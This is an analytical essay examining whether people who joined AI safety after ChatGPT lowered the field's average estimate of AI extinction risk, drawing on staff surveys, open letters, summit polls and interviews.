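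### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

A few academics came to AI safety because they were frightened. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, now chairs the International AI Safety Report. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying he had thought AI of this kind was decades or centuries away, then realised it "might be just in a few years". He has called the present course Russian roulette with humanity. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The median machine-learning researcher also gave 10% in December 2024, but Hinton's estimate is more alarming because he was speaking of literal extinction within ten years, while the researchers'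 question included disempowerment and had no deadline.

Bengio changed his mind about the risk and then made AI safety his main work. Entrants like him raise the field's average estimate. Surveys of the field before and after he joined would show a composition effect, because a worried newcomer had arrived, even though the cause was a person revising his estimate. The same is true of any less famous academic who switched to AI safety because ChatGPT alarmed them. Comparing newcomers with earlier members can show that the change in membership affected the average, but it can't show that nobody changed their mind.

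The famous converts have only a tiny direct effect on the field's mean estimate. If ten people with estimates of 50% joined a field of 1,100 whose mean is 25%, the mean would rise by about 0.2 points. The converts matter more because of the students and colleagues who follow them, but nobody has measured how worried those people are.

Many more academics signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it is good evidence of concern but not of a high p(doom), since a researcher who put the chance at 1% could also agree with the statement. A computer vision professor who signed and kept working on computer vision is still a machine-learning academic, and the AI safety field's average estimate should include only signatories who made safety their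 main work.

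## What staff at AI companies believe

Companies that build frontier AI models employ some members of the AI safety field and far more people outside it. An average for "lab staff" would mix three groups:

- early staff who joined because they feared the technology and wanted careful people to build it;
- later recruits to safety teams;
- everyone else, including the engineers who train the models and the people who sell them.

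The third group is by far the largest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a LinkedIn count of 10,473 OpenAI employees in July 2026. McAleese counted 15 technical safety workers there in 2025. Even if the actual number of safety workers was ten times higher, they would be under 2% of the company.

Anthropic fits the description of the first group best. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted AI built more carefully, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. OpenAI's early staff are harder to describe. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, written in August 2022 while he worked there, called it a misconception that its leaders dismissed existential risk. A commenter disagreed, having heard that a very senior person there needed a basic alignment concept explained. The OpenAI respondents to Bensinger's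 2021 survey averaged about 21%, but they worked on long-term AI topics, so their answers may not represent their colleagues' views.

### How growth can weaken the filter

Vojta Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could fill up with people who underestimate the danger, without anyone planning it. In his example, a decision has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and people's guesses about that chance vary at random. If the company hires only people whose guesses are low enough to accept the decision, its whole staff will sincerely believe the decision is fine. Kovarik offered this as a possible mechanism and didn't claim to know how much it matters in real companies.

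Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the comments that selective hiring was "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff didn't take existential risk from AI seriously.

If he is right, people with high estimates of extinction risk are less likely to join OpenAI, though they are more likely to enter the field. The invented candidates in the earlier worked example had a mean estimate of 10.2%. If everyone at 30% or above refused to work for a company, the mean among the remaining candidates would be 4.4%.

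Another commenter called it insane that the heads of AI companies warn of extinction while most of their own staff don't take them seriously. Gao thought this was pretty normal. He doubted that the average Amazon employee had strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and wrote that for most people "their job is just a job". In his view, they care about their pay, enjoyable work, pleasant colleagues, and their families.

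He also explained why growth makes this more likely. Hiring is much harder for a company that accepts only people who share its outlook, and OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. At that speed, he wrote, recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old culture with them and cluster with others from the same place. If OpenAI doubled every year from ChatGPT's release until July 2026, staff who joined before the release would make up at most 8% of the company. Suppose their estimates of extinction risk averaged 20% and those of later hires averaged 5%. The company's mean would be about 6%, even if none of the early staff had changed their minds.

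Gao labelled his comment a guess, and "not a serious thing" is hard to turn into a probability. In another forum discussion, someone who works on capabilities at OpenAI said dangerous superintelligence was probably the number one threat to humanity, but saw only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. Gao might have counted that person as taking the risk seriously, but their p(doom) for this century could be lower than that of a colleague who never thinks about the subject and would say 5% if asked.

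A high p(doom) can also be a reason to join an AI company. Another commenter pointed out that staff often think the world is safer if their own company survives, because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. A company with a reputation for caution could keep attracting worried people as it grows, so growth may have reduced the share of worried staff less at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

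Safety teams can be more selective than the companies around them because they need far fewer people. But Gao says that alignment work at OpenAI gets a huge boost if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model the public already uses. Such work suits good engineers who have no particular fear of extinction. This is probably the most plausible reason why later safety recruits might have lower estimates of extinction risk than earlier ones, but nobody has measured whether they do.

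### Four famous estimates

Nobody seems to have published a poll that sampled from a list of AI company employees and asked for their p(doom). When Fortune (2026) reported on fears inside the companies, it cited AI Impacts' 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers, which wasn't limited to company staff.

The nearest substitute is a handful of public statements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected these in September 2026:

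| Person | Role | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Academic, formerly at Google | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None given |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

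Amodei's number is the highest, but he isn't necessarily more worried than Hubinger. His estimate covers futures that go really badly without killing everyone, and futures that go badly long after Hubinger's ten years. Axios also quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and had just joined its board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. His prediction doesn't give a p(doom) without his odds that they will build it that way.

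All four people in the table were prominent before they gave these numbers, and one of them no longer works for an AI company. Their estimates show that some people in senior posts are very worried, but can't be used to infer what someone who joined a safety team in 2024 believes.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many more staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The letter says there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone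 to slow down now.

Someone with almost any p(doom) could agree to the letter. Mowshowitz, who supports it, thinks it is deliberately vague about existential risk so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI disliked the vagueness. He called the letter's opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed" one way of saying that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%.

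The signatories' comments show how much their views of the risk differ. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on GitHub on launch day, includes 70 comments. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", while another Anthropic employee didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee wanted more effort to go into understanding AI even if the risk is very low. If each had given a number, the answers could easily have ranged from 1% to 80%.

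Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of people from each company who signed the letter on the first evening by the company's LinkedIn headcount. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The order is believable as a ranking of how worried each workforce is, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, which made it easy for their employees to follow. Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so many of those who didn't sign may not have known about the letter in time.

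The list shows that support for such tools extends well beyond the safety teams. It includes recruiters, an account executive who sells to the public sector, and Anthropic's head of pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Some of the comments describe people changing their minds. One Anthropic employee wrote that things were moving a lot faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and that he was quite scared. A Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI systems can do still found the recent pace shocking. Recruits who were unworried when they joined in 2023 may have become worried since.

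### What staff can afford to say

Jacob Coxon was one of the Anthropic employees who signed in July. On 8 September he resigned, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies. He therefore started after ChatGPT's release and worked outside the safety teams, so he is a counterexample to the idea that such recruits don't worry about extinction. He said many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, which fits Gao's guess, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to win the race.

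Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic cost him money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains that Anthropic employees come to own their shares after six months, and he left after four. NDTV adds that he still holds OpenAI stock, and that most people who had left and spoken out before him had stayed for years and sold their shares first. He had no Anthropic shares to promote, and he stood to lose money if his warning hurt OpenAI. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his colleagues agreed with him. The nature of his warning also leaves his own estimate unclear, since "could kill us all" is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction.

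Equity also complicates comparisons between early and later staff. Employees with unvested shares have a strong reason not to criticise the company in public, and recent recruits are the most likely to hold such shares. Early staff have often made enough money to criticise it freely. Later recruits could therefore sound calmer than early staff even if both groups had the same estimates of the risk.

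Some people suspect the opposite bias. Axios reports that many readers took Hubinger's post, in which he backed Coxon and gave his own estimate, for either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". The post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and alarming claims might persuade investors that the technology is powerful. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control, which would be unlikely to help sell shares.

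According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so an OpenAI engineer took little risk by signing it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories at launch withheld their names.

At other companies, the official position may discourage staff from talking about extinction at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mentioned extreme risks, although its leaders often discussed them in interviews, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek didn't discuss them. Companies' positions can also change with the political climate. The institute's next edition records that Altman urged US senators to license AI development in 2023, then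 told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, public estimates from company leaders are more likely to be too low than too high.

People who leave AI companies can sometimes speak more freely. But in a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. The Hill reports that six of them signed anonymously. People who leave are also a poor sample of staff, because alarm is one reason people leave. Fortune (2025) described an "exodus" of safety researchers from OpenAI. Someone who moves from OpenAI's safety team to a non-profit may lower OpenAI's average p(doom), but the field's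 average stays the same because they still work in the field.

### Are later recruits less worried?

The closest thing to a comparison of early and later staff is a remark by Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff have usually been around longer, so the remark is consistent with later recruits having lower estimates. But companies also hire senior people from outside. Senior staff know more about what the next models can do, and some may have become worried as they were promoted. Marks was giving his impression of AI developers' staff in general, and didn't separate the safety teams from everyone else.

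Across the whole workforce of AI companies, later recruits probably have lower estimates of extinction risk than earlier ones, at least at OpenAI. Gao's guess and Coxon's description both support this, and a company that doubles in size year after year is unlikely to keep hiring mainly people who fear its product. But most of those recruits aren't in the AI safety field.

The evidence doesn't show whether later recruits to safety teams give lower estimates of extinction risk. Neel Nanda's impression is that his safety colleagues mostly care about existential risk, which makes a collapse in their estimates unlikely but is compatible with a fall from, say, 30% to 15%. One place to start is the letter, which had 867 named signatories at launch. Anyone could look up when many of them were hired, but would still have to ask each one for an estimate.

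## Surveys of the AI safety field since 2022

No published survey of the AI safety field since 2022 seems to report p(doom) by the year people joined. The two most useful surveys each cover one of these two variables. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers how long they had been in the field, but its write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports no p(doom) estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security collected p(doom) estimates from attendees and published 59 of them, but they published nothing about when those attendees had joined the field.

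### Alignment researchers in early 2024

AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 for each eligible respondent. According to its *Survey for alignment researchers!*, this and related surveys had raised about $10,000 for charity by 9 March. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation.

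About 40% of respondents had been in the field for two years or more, about 35% for between one and two years, and about 25% for a year or less. ChatGPT had come out some 15 months before the survey, so the last group all joined after its release, while those in the middle group may have joined before or after it. If the middle group joined at a steady rate, about a third of all respondents entered the field after ChatGPT came out.

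More than 60% of the sample agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". If two-thirds of the sample joined the field before ChatGPT, they could account for all of that support, so the result doesn't show that any later entrants agreed. People with under two years in the field made up 60% of the sample, so at least a third of them must have agreed, even if every longer-standing researcher did too.

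One respondent used the company's online analysis tool to split the answers by whether people had published a paper. About 55% of those who had published supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of the rest. If newcomers were less worried, one would expect the opposite, since people without a paper are presumably newer on average. The 20-point gap is a little over two standard errors in a sample of this size, so it is probably not just chance. But publication is a rough guide to when someone joined, since a machine-learning academic with thirty papers might have switched to safety in 2023, and someone who had run reading groups since 2019 might never have published.

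Support for a pause is also only a rough guide to p(doom). Of the personality traits and moral values that AE Studio measured, how much respondents valued liberty best predicted their answers on pausing. Presumably people who dislike government restrictions are less likely to want a pause, whatever they think the risk is. Another problem is that the question combined two policies. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, conceded that the answers couldn't show whether researchers wanted a full pause or only a dramatic slowdown. He said the aim was to find out whether they thought the current pace of progress was acceptable.

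AE Studio published one comparison by experience, but it was about the sex ratio, not risk. When someone from MATS asked whether more experienced researchers were more likely to be men, the company replied that it saw no major differences by experience, with roughly nine men to every woman in most of the groups it checked.

The company's parallel survey of about 250 active effective altruists is more relevant. It found no significant difference between newer and older members in how promising they considered work on AI risk, whatever level of experience was used to divide the two groups. If newer members cared much less about AI, a sample of that size would probably have shown it. However, the survey was for people who did not work on technical alignment, and someone can find a cause promising without thinking that disaster is likely.

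AE Studio also put the anonymised answers online, in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. Anyone could use them to compare support for a pause among more and less experienced alignment researchers, which would be a better test than comparing people with and without papers. The answers still wouldn't provide a p(doom), because respondents answered on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

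### Were they really alignment researchers?

One reader who had started the survey and given up expected it to attract junior people on the edge of the field, because AE Studio was little known and senior researchers had less time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and listed respondents' employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. It also argued that raising $40 for charity with a 15-minute survey amounted to $160 an hour for people's time.

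The list of respondents' employers didn't include MIRI or Google DeepMind, although some respondents didn't say where they worked. MIRI's absence could matter a lot, because five people from MIRI had raised the mean of the 2021 survey by several points.

The donations may have attracted some people who wouldn't otherwise have taken part. The respondent who compared published and unpublished researchers had heard about the survey in a chat group for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme whose funding was in doubt, and wanted to earn the camp the $40 donation. This person wasn't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. Alignment researchers directed 93 donations, 37 of them to the camp, although only seven of the 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

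Other polls also use the label "alignment researcher" loosely. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* surveyed 15 "alignment researchers", including the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo.

If the critic was right that AE Studio's sample was junior, the survey is poor evidence of what leading researchers think but good evidence about newcomers, whom later surveys of leaders mostly missed. It would have been the best evidence available on whether newcomers are less worried if it had also asked respondents for a probability.

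AE Studio asked respondents to guess what other alignment researchers believed, and they often guessed wrong. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before such AI arrives. If newcomers tend to adopt what they think is the prevailing view, these mistakes could make them more pessimistic than the people they are copying. The survey doesn't show whether this happens, and respondents who misjudge their colleagues' timelines might still estimate their colleagues' p(doom) correctly.

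### Leaders at the 2026 summit

The organisers of the 2026 summit surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published had a mean p(doom) of 34.1% and a median of 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more, which is why the mean is well above the median.

The standard deviation was 24.2 points, so the mean has a standard error of about three points. Another 59 people chosen in the same way could easily have averaged 30% or 38%.

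No published answer from the summit was below 5%, the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023, but answers to the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers had ranged from 0.1% to 100%, as Astral Codex Ten noted. This doesn't show that people with very low estimates had left the field, since few of them would be leading it.

The summit's question also covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and didn't mention AI, which is unusual for a measure of p(doom). One attendee thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological advancement, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The mean p(doom) for AI alone must therefore be somewhat below 34%. The difference is probably small, since attendees mostly worry about AI, but it could be several percentage points.

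Attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher p(doom) estimates. The correlation was weak (−0.25), with differences in expected dates accounting for about 6% of the variation in p(doom). This slightly supports the idea that people who joined the field because ChatGPT had made advanced AI seem close would be more worried than average, but in a group of 59 the correlation could be due to chance.

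The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, averaged −0.14. Human use of AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Respondents could also choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

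The question was about where additional effort should go, and the field already puts much of its effort into misalignment, so these answers aren't necessarily a sign that the field has become less afraid of AI itself. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% could want more work on dictators because hardly anyone was doing it. One attendee said their answers mainly reflected which problems were neglected.

A commenter suspected that respondents had also understood the question differently, and that some may have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something. The lean against work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from people who expected human-level AI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more of it. None of this shows whether the people who wanted less work on misalignment had joined the field recently.

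One attendee commented on recent entrants, writing that most AI safety fellowships act as "internship programmes for the labs". The attendee considered this fine but thought recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important. The comment is about where newcomers end up working, not how worried they are.

### The invitation list

When the organisers published the results, one commenter objected that they had heavily selected the attendees for a particular set of views, which the commenter associated with effective altruism and with Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Many people in the movement use these shared offices. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

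The commenter's larger complaint was that the organisers had polled an echo chamber: they invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, and gave them memos by central figures who promoted those ideas before polling them. The results were presented as what "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety believe.

An organiser accepted that the group was selected, and thought this reasonable for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had influenced people as much as the commenter implied. Soon after launch, attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, and some would have thought about these questions long before. The organiser had the impression that attendees held a wide range of views, and the spread of answers from 5% to 95% supports that. The argument also matters more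 for the questions about resources than for p(doom), since the disputed memos were about which risks to prioritise.

Another commenter said that the organiser had missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk. The commenter listed people around MIRI, people around the campaign group PauseAI, machine-learning academics, people around Anthropic, and people who study how society and many AI systems will interact. An attendee replied that about two and a half of these five groups were "decently" represented. The commenter also objected to the label "leaders", arguing that only a few people in each group are leading thinkers and that a gathering as large as the summit must include many others.

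Inviting more MIRI staff and PauseAI campaigners would probably have raised the mean, and inviting more machine-learning academics would probably have lowered it. If the people who attended represent 30% of the field and everyone else averages 18%, as machine-learning researchers did in December 2024, the field's mean is 23%. If everyone else averages 45% instead, it is about 42%. This gap of about 19 points comes entirely from a guess about people the organisers didn't poll, and it is roughly as large as the difference between the means of the 2020 and 2021 surveys of the field. The 30% is also one commenter's guess, and it was about the share of ideas rather than people.

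The summit probably also underrepresented newcomers. Some people who joined the field in 2023 are running organisations by 2026, but most people with two or three years' experience are not leaders. The few who got an invitation had already impressed the people who decided whom to invite.

A survey of the same event in 2023 would have been useful for comparison, but no p(doom) results from that meeting seem to be public. *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, an announcement by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), describes an invitation-only meeting of about 160 people shortly after ChatGPT's release. The meeting was for professionals working directly or indirectly on existential risk, and CEA hoped it would especially help people with fewer contacts in the field. If the 2026 event was about as large, the 59 published answers came from a little over a third of attendees.

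### A company where the median was 80%

In April 2023, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, polled its staff and got 23 responses. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports a median probability of 70% and a mean of 59% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because people can't control advanced AI. When the question also covered misuse, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. No respondent gave a probability below 10% for either question.

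Sala based the questions on earlier public surveys, and the wording is nearly identical to that of AI Impacts. Machine-learning researchers who answered the general question in 2022 and 2023 gave a median of 5%, and the median at Conjecture was 16 times as high. Conjecture's staff also gave higher answers to the broader question than to the narrower one, while the machine-learning researchers did not. Conjecture's staff answered both questions, which probably made it easier to be consistent.

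The poll provides only weak evidence about cohorts. Conjecture was about a year old, so nobody had worked there for long. Some of its staff may have been in the field for years, and Sala doesn't report when any of them entered it. Still, an organisation could evidently recruit very worried staff in a short time, around when the field was starting to grow quickly.

Including or leaving out one such company could change the result of a field survey, as MIRI's share did in 2021. If 22 people with Conjecture's mean of 71% had joined the 59 at the summit, the combined mean would have been 44%, ten points higher. The combined figure is not a meaningful estimate, because the questions differ in their deadlines and in whether they mention AI. Conjecture's question had no deadline, although Sala suspected that most of the staff were thinking roughly of this century.

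### Interviews with 17 experts

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in AI safety for the research organisation FAR AI. McLean asked for their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and published the answers in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) as a chart without stating an average. Many interviewees had little confidence in their numbers or thought the question unhelpful.

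An average would not have been very informative, because McLean chose people for their seniority and for the variety of their opinions and backgrounds, and partly by whom he could easily reach. He approached MIRI staff, but none were available. Everyone he asked already accepted to some extent that AI was an existential risk.

The interviews show how far apart people in the field can be. Nora Belrose gave an AI takeover about a 1% chance. She was more worried that AI would lock in extreme inequality, which she put at about 5% and thought could be a "fate worse than death". Her p(doom) is therefore around 1% or 6%, depending on whether it includes that outcome. Alex Turner thought a takeover was possible only if a person told an AI system to carry it out. Seven of the 17 interviewees at least partly accepted the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean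 warns that the rest didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview.

He found more opposition to the field's traditional views than he had expected. Newcomers could be one reason, but he chose his sample partly for disagreement and doesn't separate the answers by when people joined the field. The opposition also had other causes. Turner, for example, argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want, which older theories hadn't predicted. That argument could have persuaded veterans as easily as newcomers.

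AE Studio's statement combined pausing AI development with slowing it down, so someone who opposed a pause but wanted tougher regulation to slow the companies down could have agreed with it. In the interviews, three people wanted to slow AI development in some way, while three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

Only one remark was directly about newcomers as a group. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, recalled some people in AI safety complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were flooding in, and that the field wasn't as much fun as it had been. She told the story to criticise the field's insularity, and didn't say whether those people also thought newcomers were too relaxed about the risk.

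Four interviewees thought that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, said there were "probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If newcomers defer to veterans, their estimates may move towards the veterans' before anyone surveys them.

Some data on what people believe before they take a job in AI safety may already exist. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, someone involved in the Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety hackathons, offered to share anonymised results privately. The results included participants' attitudes before and after an event, a survey about p(doom), and a survey in which 70 people described what had convinced them about AI risk. People who attend a hackathon are often new to the subject, so these results could show what potential newcomers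 believe, but most participants presumably never take a job in the field.

### The policy side

AE Studio surveyed only technical researchers, but McAleese's headcounts suggest that policy, governance and advocacy have grown faster than technical research. The best baseline for opinion in those areas is a survey that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, ran in October and November 2022, finishing just as ChatGPT was released. Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people who seemed knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reports that 107 of them replied, and that the questions included how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

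Nearly all of those people had joined the field before ChatGPT, so Rethink Priorities could survey them again and compare their answers with those of people who joined later. The main difficulty would be the longtermist label, because a list of longtermists might not include a former civil servant who now works on AI regulation, however worried they were about AI.

### How large a survey would have to be

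Surveys of a few dozen people are too small to find a moderate difference between cohorts. Suppose newcomers average 10 points below veterans, and answers in both groups vary as much as they did at the summit. If half of the 59 attendees had been newcomers, the gap would have been about 1.6 standard errors. AE Studio's larger sample, in which perhaps a third were newcomers, would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, a survey would need about 90 people in each group. That is realistic in a field of more than a thousand people, provided the organisers can find newcomers who don't go to summits or read the forums.

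| Survey | Sample | Wording | Mean | Median | Tenure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, April 2023 (Sala) | 23 staff of one company | Extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control of AI, no deadline | 59% | 70% | None |
| Conjecture, April 2023 (Sala) | The same staff | The same outcome from AI in general, including misuse, no deadline | 71% | 80% | None |
| FAR AI, March 2023 to February 2024 (McLean) | 17 experts, none from MIRI | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | Not stated | Not stated | None |
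| AE Studio, early 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers, mostly from forum posts | Support for "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI (over 60% agreed) | No p(doom) | No p(doom) | About 40% had two years or more |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees, by invitation | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 34.1% | 25% | None |

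## Did the newcomers lower the estimates?

The published averages show no clear fall. The mean estimate was 23% in Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey, about 40% in Bensinger's 2021 survey and 34.1% at the 2026 summit. There is little else to use as a baseline. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*, a list from May 2023, has only two surveys of safety and governance experts.

Newcomers could still have lowered the average. The dilution claim is that the field's mean is lower than it would have been without them, and nobody can observe what it would have been. If GPT-4 frightened members who were already in the field, their higher estimates could have offset the newcomers' lower ones.

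To apply the formula from the worked example, McAleese's headcounts supply the newcomers' share, about 64%, and the surveys supply the overall means. Nobody has measured how far incumbents revised their estimates or how far newcomers differ from them, so very different histories fit the same numbers:

- Incumbents started at Bensinger's 40% and never changed their minds. Newcomers averaged 31%, as machine-learning academics might if the most worried were four times as likely to switch as the least worried. The mean fell to 34%, entirely because of the newcomers.
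- Incumbents started at Clarke and colleagues' 23% and rose to 50%, while newcomers averaged 25%. The incumbents' revision added 27 points and the newcomers took away 16, so the mean rose to 34% despite heavy dilution.

### A consistency check

The table shows what the incumbents' mean would have to be if the whole field's mean equaled the summit's 34.1%, using both the 64% share and the cautious minimum of 37%. The two means probably differed, because the summit's attendees were invited leaders and not a sample of the field's members.

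| Newcomers' mean | Incumbents' mean if newcomers are 64% | Incumbents' mean if newcomers are 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 48% |
| 18% | 63% | 44% |
| 25% | 50% | 39% |
| 31% | 40% | 36% |

If newcomers made up 64% of the field and their mean estimate was 10%, the mean among incumbents would have to be about 77%, roughly as pessimistic as the five MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey. Two groups in those proportions, with means 67 points apart, would have a combined standard deviation of at least 32 points (67 × √(0.64 × 0.36)), even if everyone within each group agreed. The standard deviation at the summit was 24.2 points, which rules out this split.

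An estimate of 18% among newcomers would pass this test only if people within each group hardly disagreed, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If newcomers' estimate were 25%, the standard deviation could be 21 points, which is more believable.

At least one of three things must be true: the field's real mean is below 34%, newcomers' mean is far from 10%, or incumbents' estimates rose sharply. A rise in incumbents' estimates could explain the numbers by itself only if newcomers made up much less than 64% of the field or averaged well above 10%.

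The 10% in the first row is doubtful because it is the median among machine-learning researchers, and the calculation needs the mean, which was about 18% in December 2024. *What will be the average p(doom)*, a prediction-market page, reports a similar gap in a smaller poll. Its creator asked 21 people at the 2025 ICLR conference for their probability of AI-caused extinction and got a median of 10% and a mean of 18.7%. Even newcomers recruited at random from such a conference would therefore average nearly twice the 10%.

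People who follow the subject closely before joining may start with much higher estimates. A commenter on a post by Grace (2023) reported that a poll of LessWrong users gave a figure of about 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who entered a forecasting contest, mostly after seeing it advertised on X or in a newsletter about AI. They were fairly junior and gave high estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Neither group is a sample of people who took safety jobs, but they show that people new to AI can be worried about it.

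### How far incumbents changed their minds

If incumbents are 36% of the field, a ten-point rise in their estimates raises the field's mean by only 3.6 points. If newcomers' estimates averaged 20 points below the incumbents' old mean, the incumbents' estimates would have had to rise by about 36 points to keep the field's mean unchanged.

One of the best-documented revisions happened before ChatGPT. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, examined the main argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he broke the catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. His first version, written in 2021, put the risk at roughly 5% by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Someone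 comparing surveys from 2021 and 2026 could easily but mistakenly attribute a change like this to ChatGPT.

In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he now gave less weight to his gut, which had been more skeptical about doom than his explicit reasoning. Part of his explanation is that a danger seems more real to people once they encounter it directly. People already in the field who had accepted the arguments in the abstract could have similarly become more worried when they first used a capable chatbot.

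According to the same essay, a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, or they should change it now. So nobody should think their estimate is more than 50% likely to double. Likewise, someone at 23% should have given themselves at most a 30% chance of ever reaching 77%. Such a rise is possible, but the news would have to surprise people who had spent years preparing for advanced AI.

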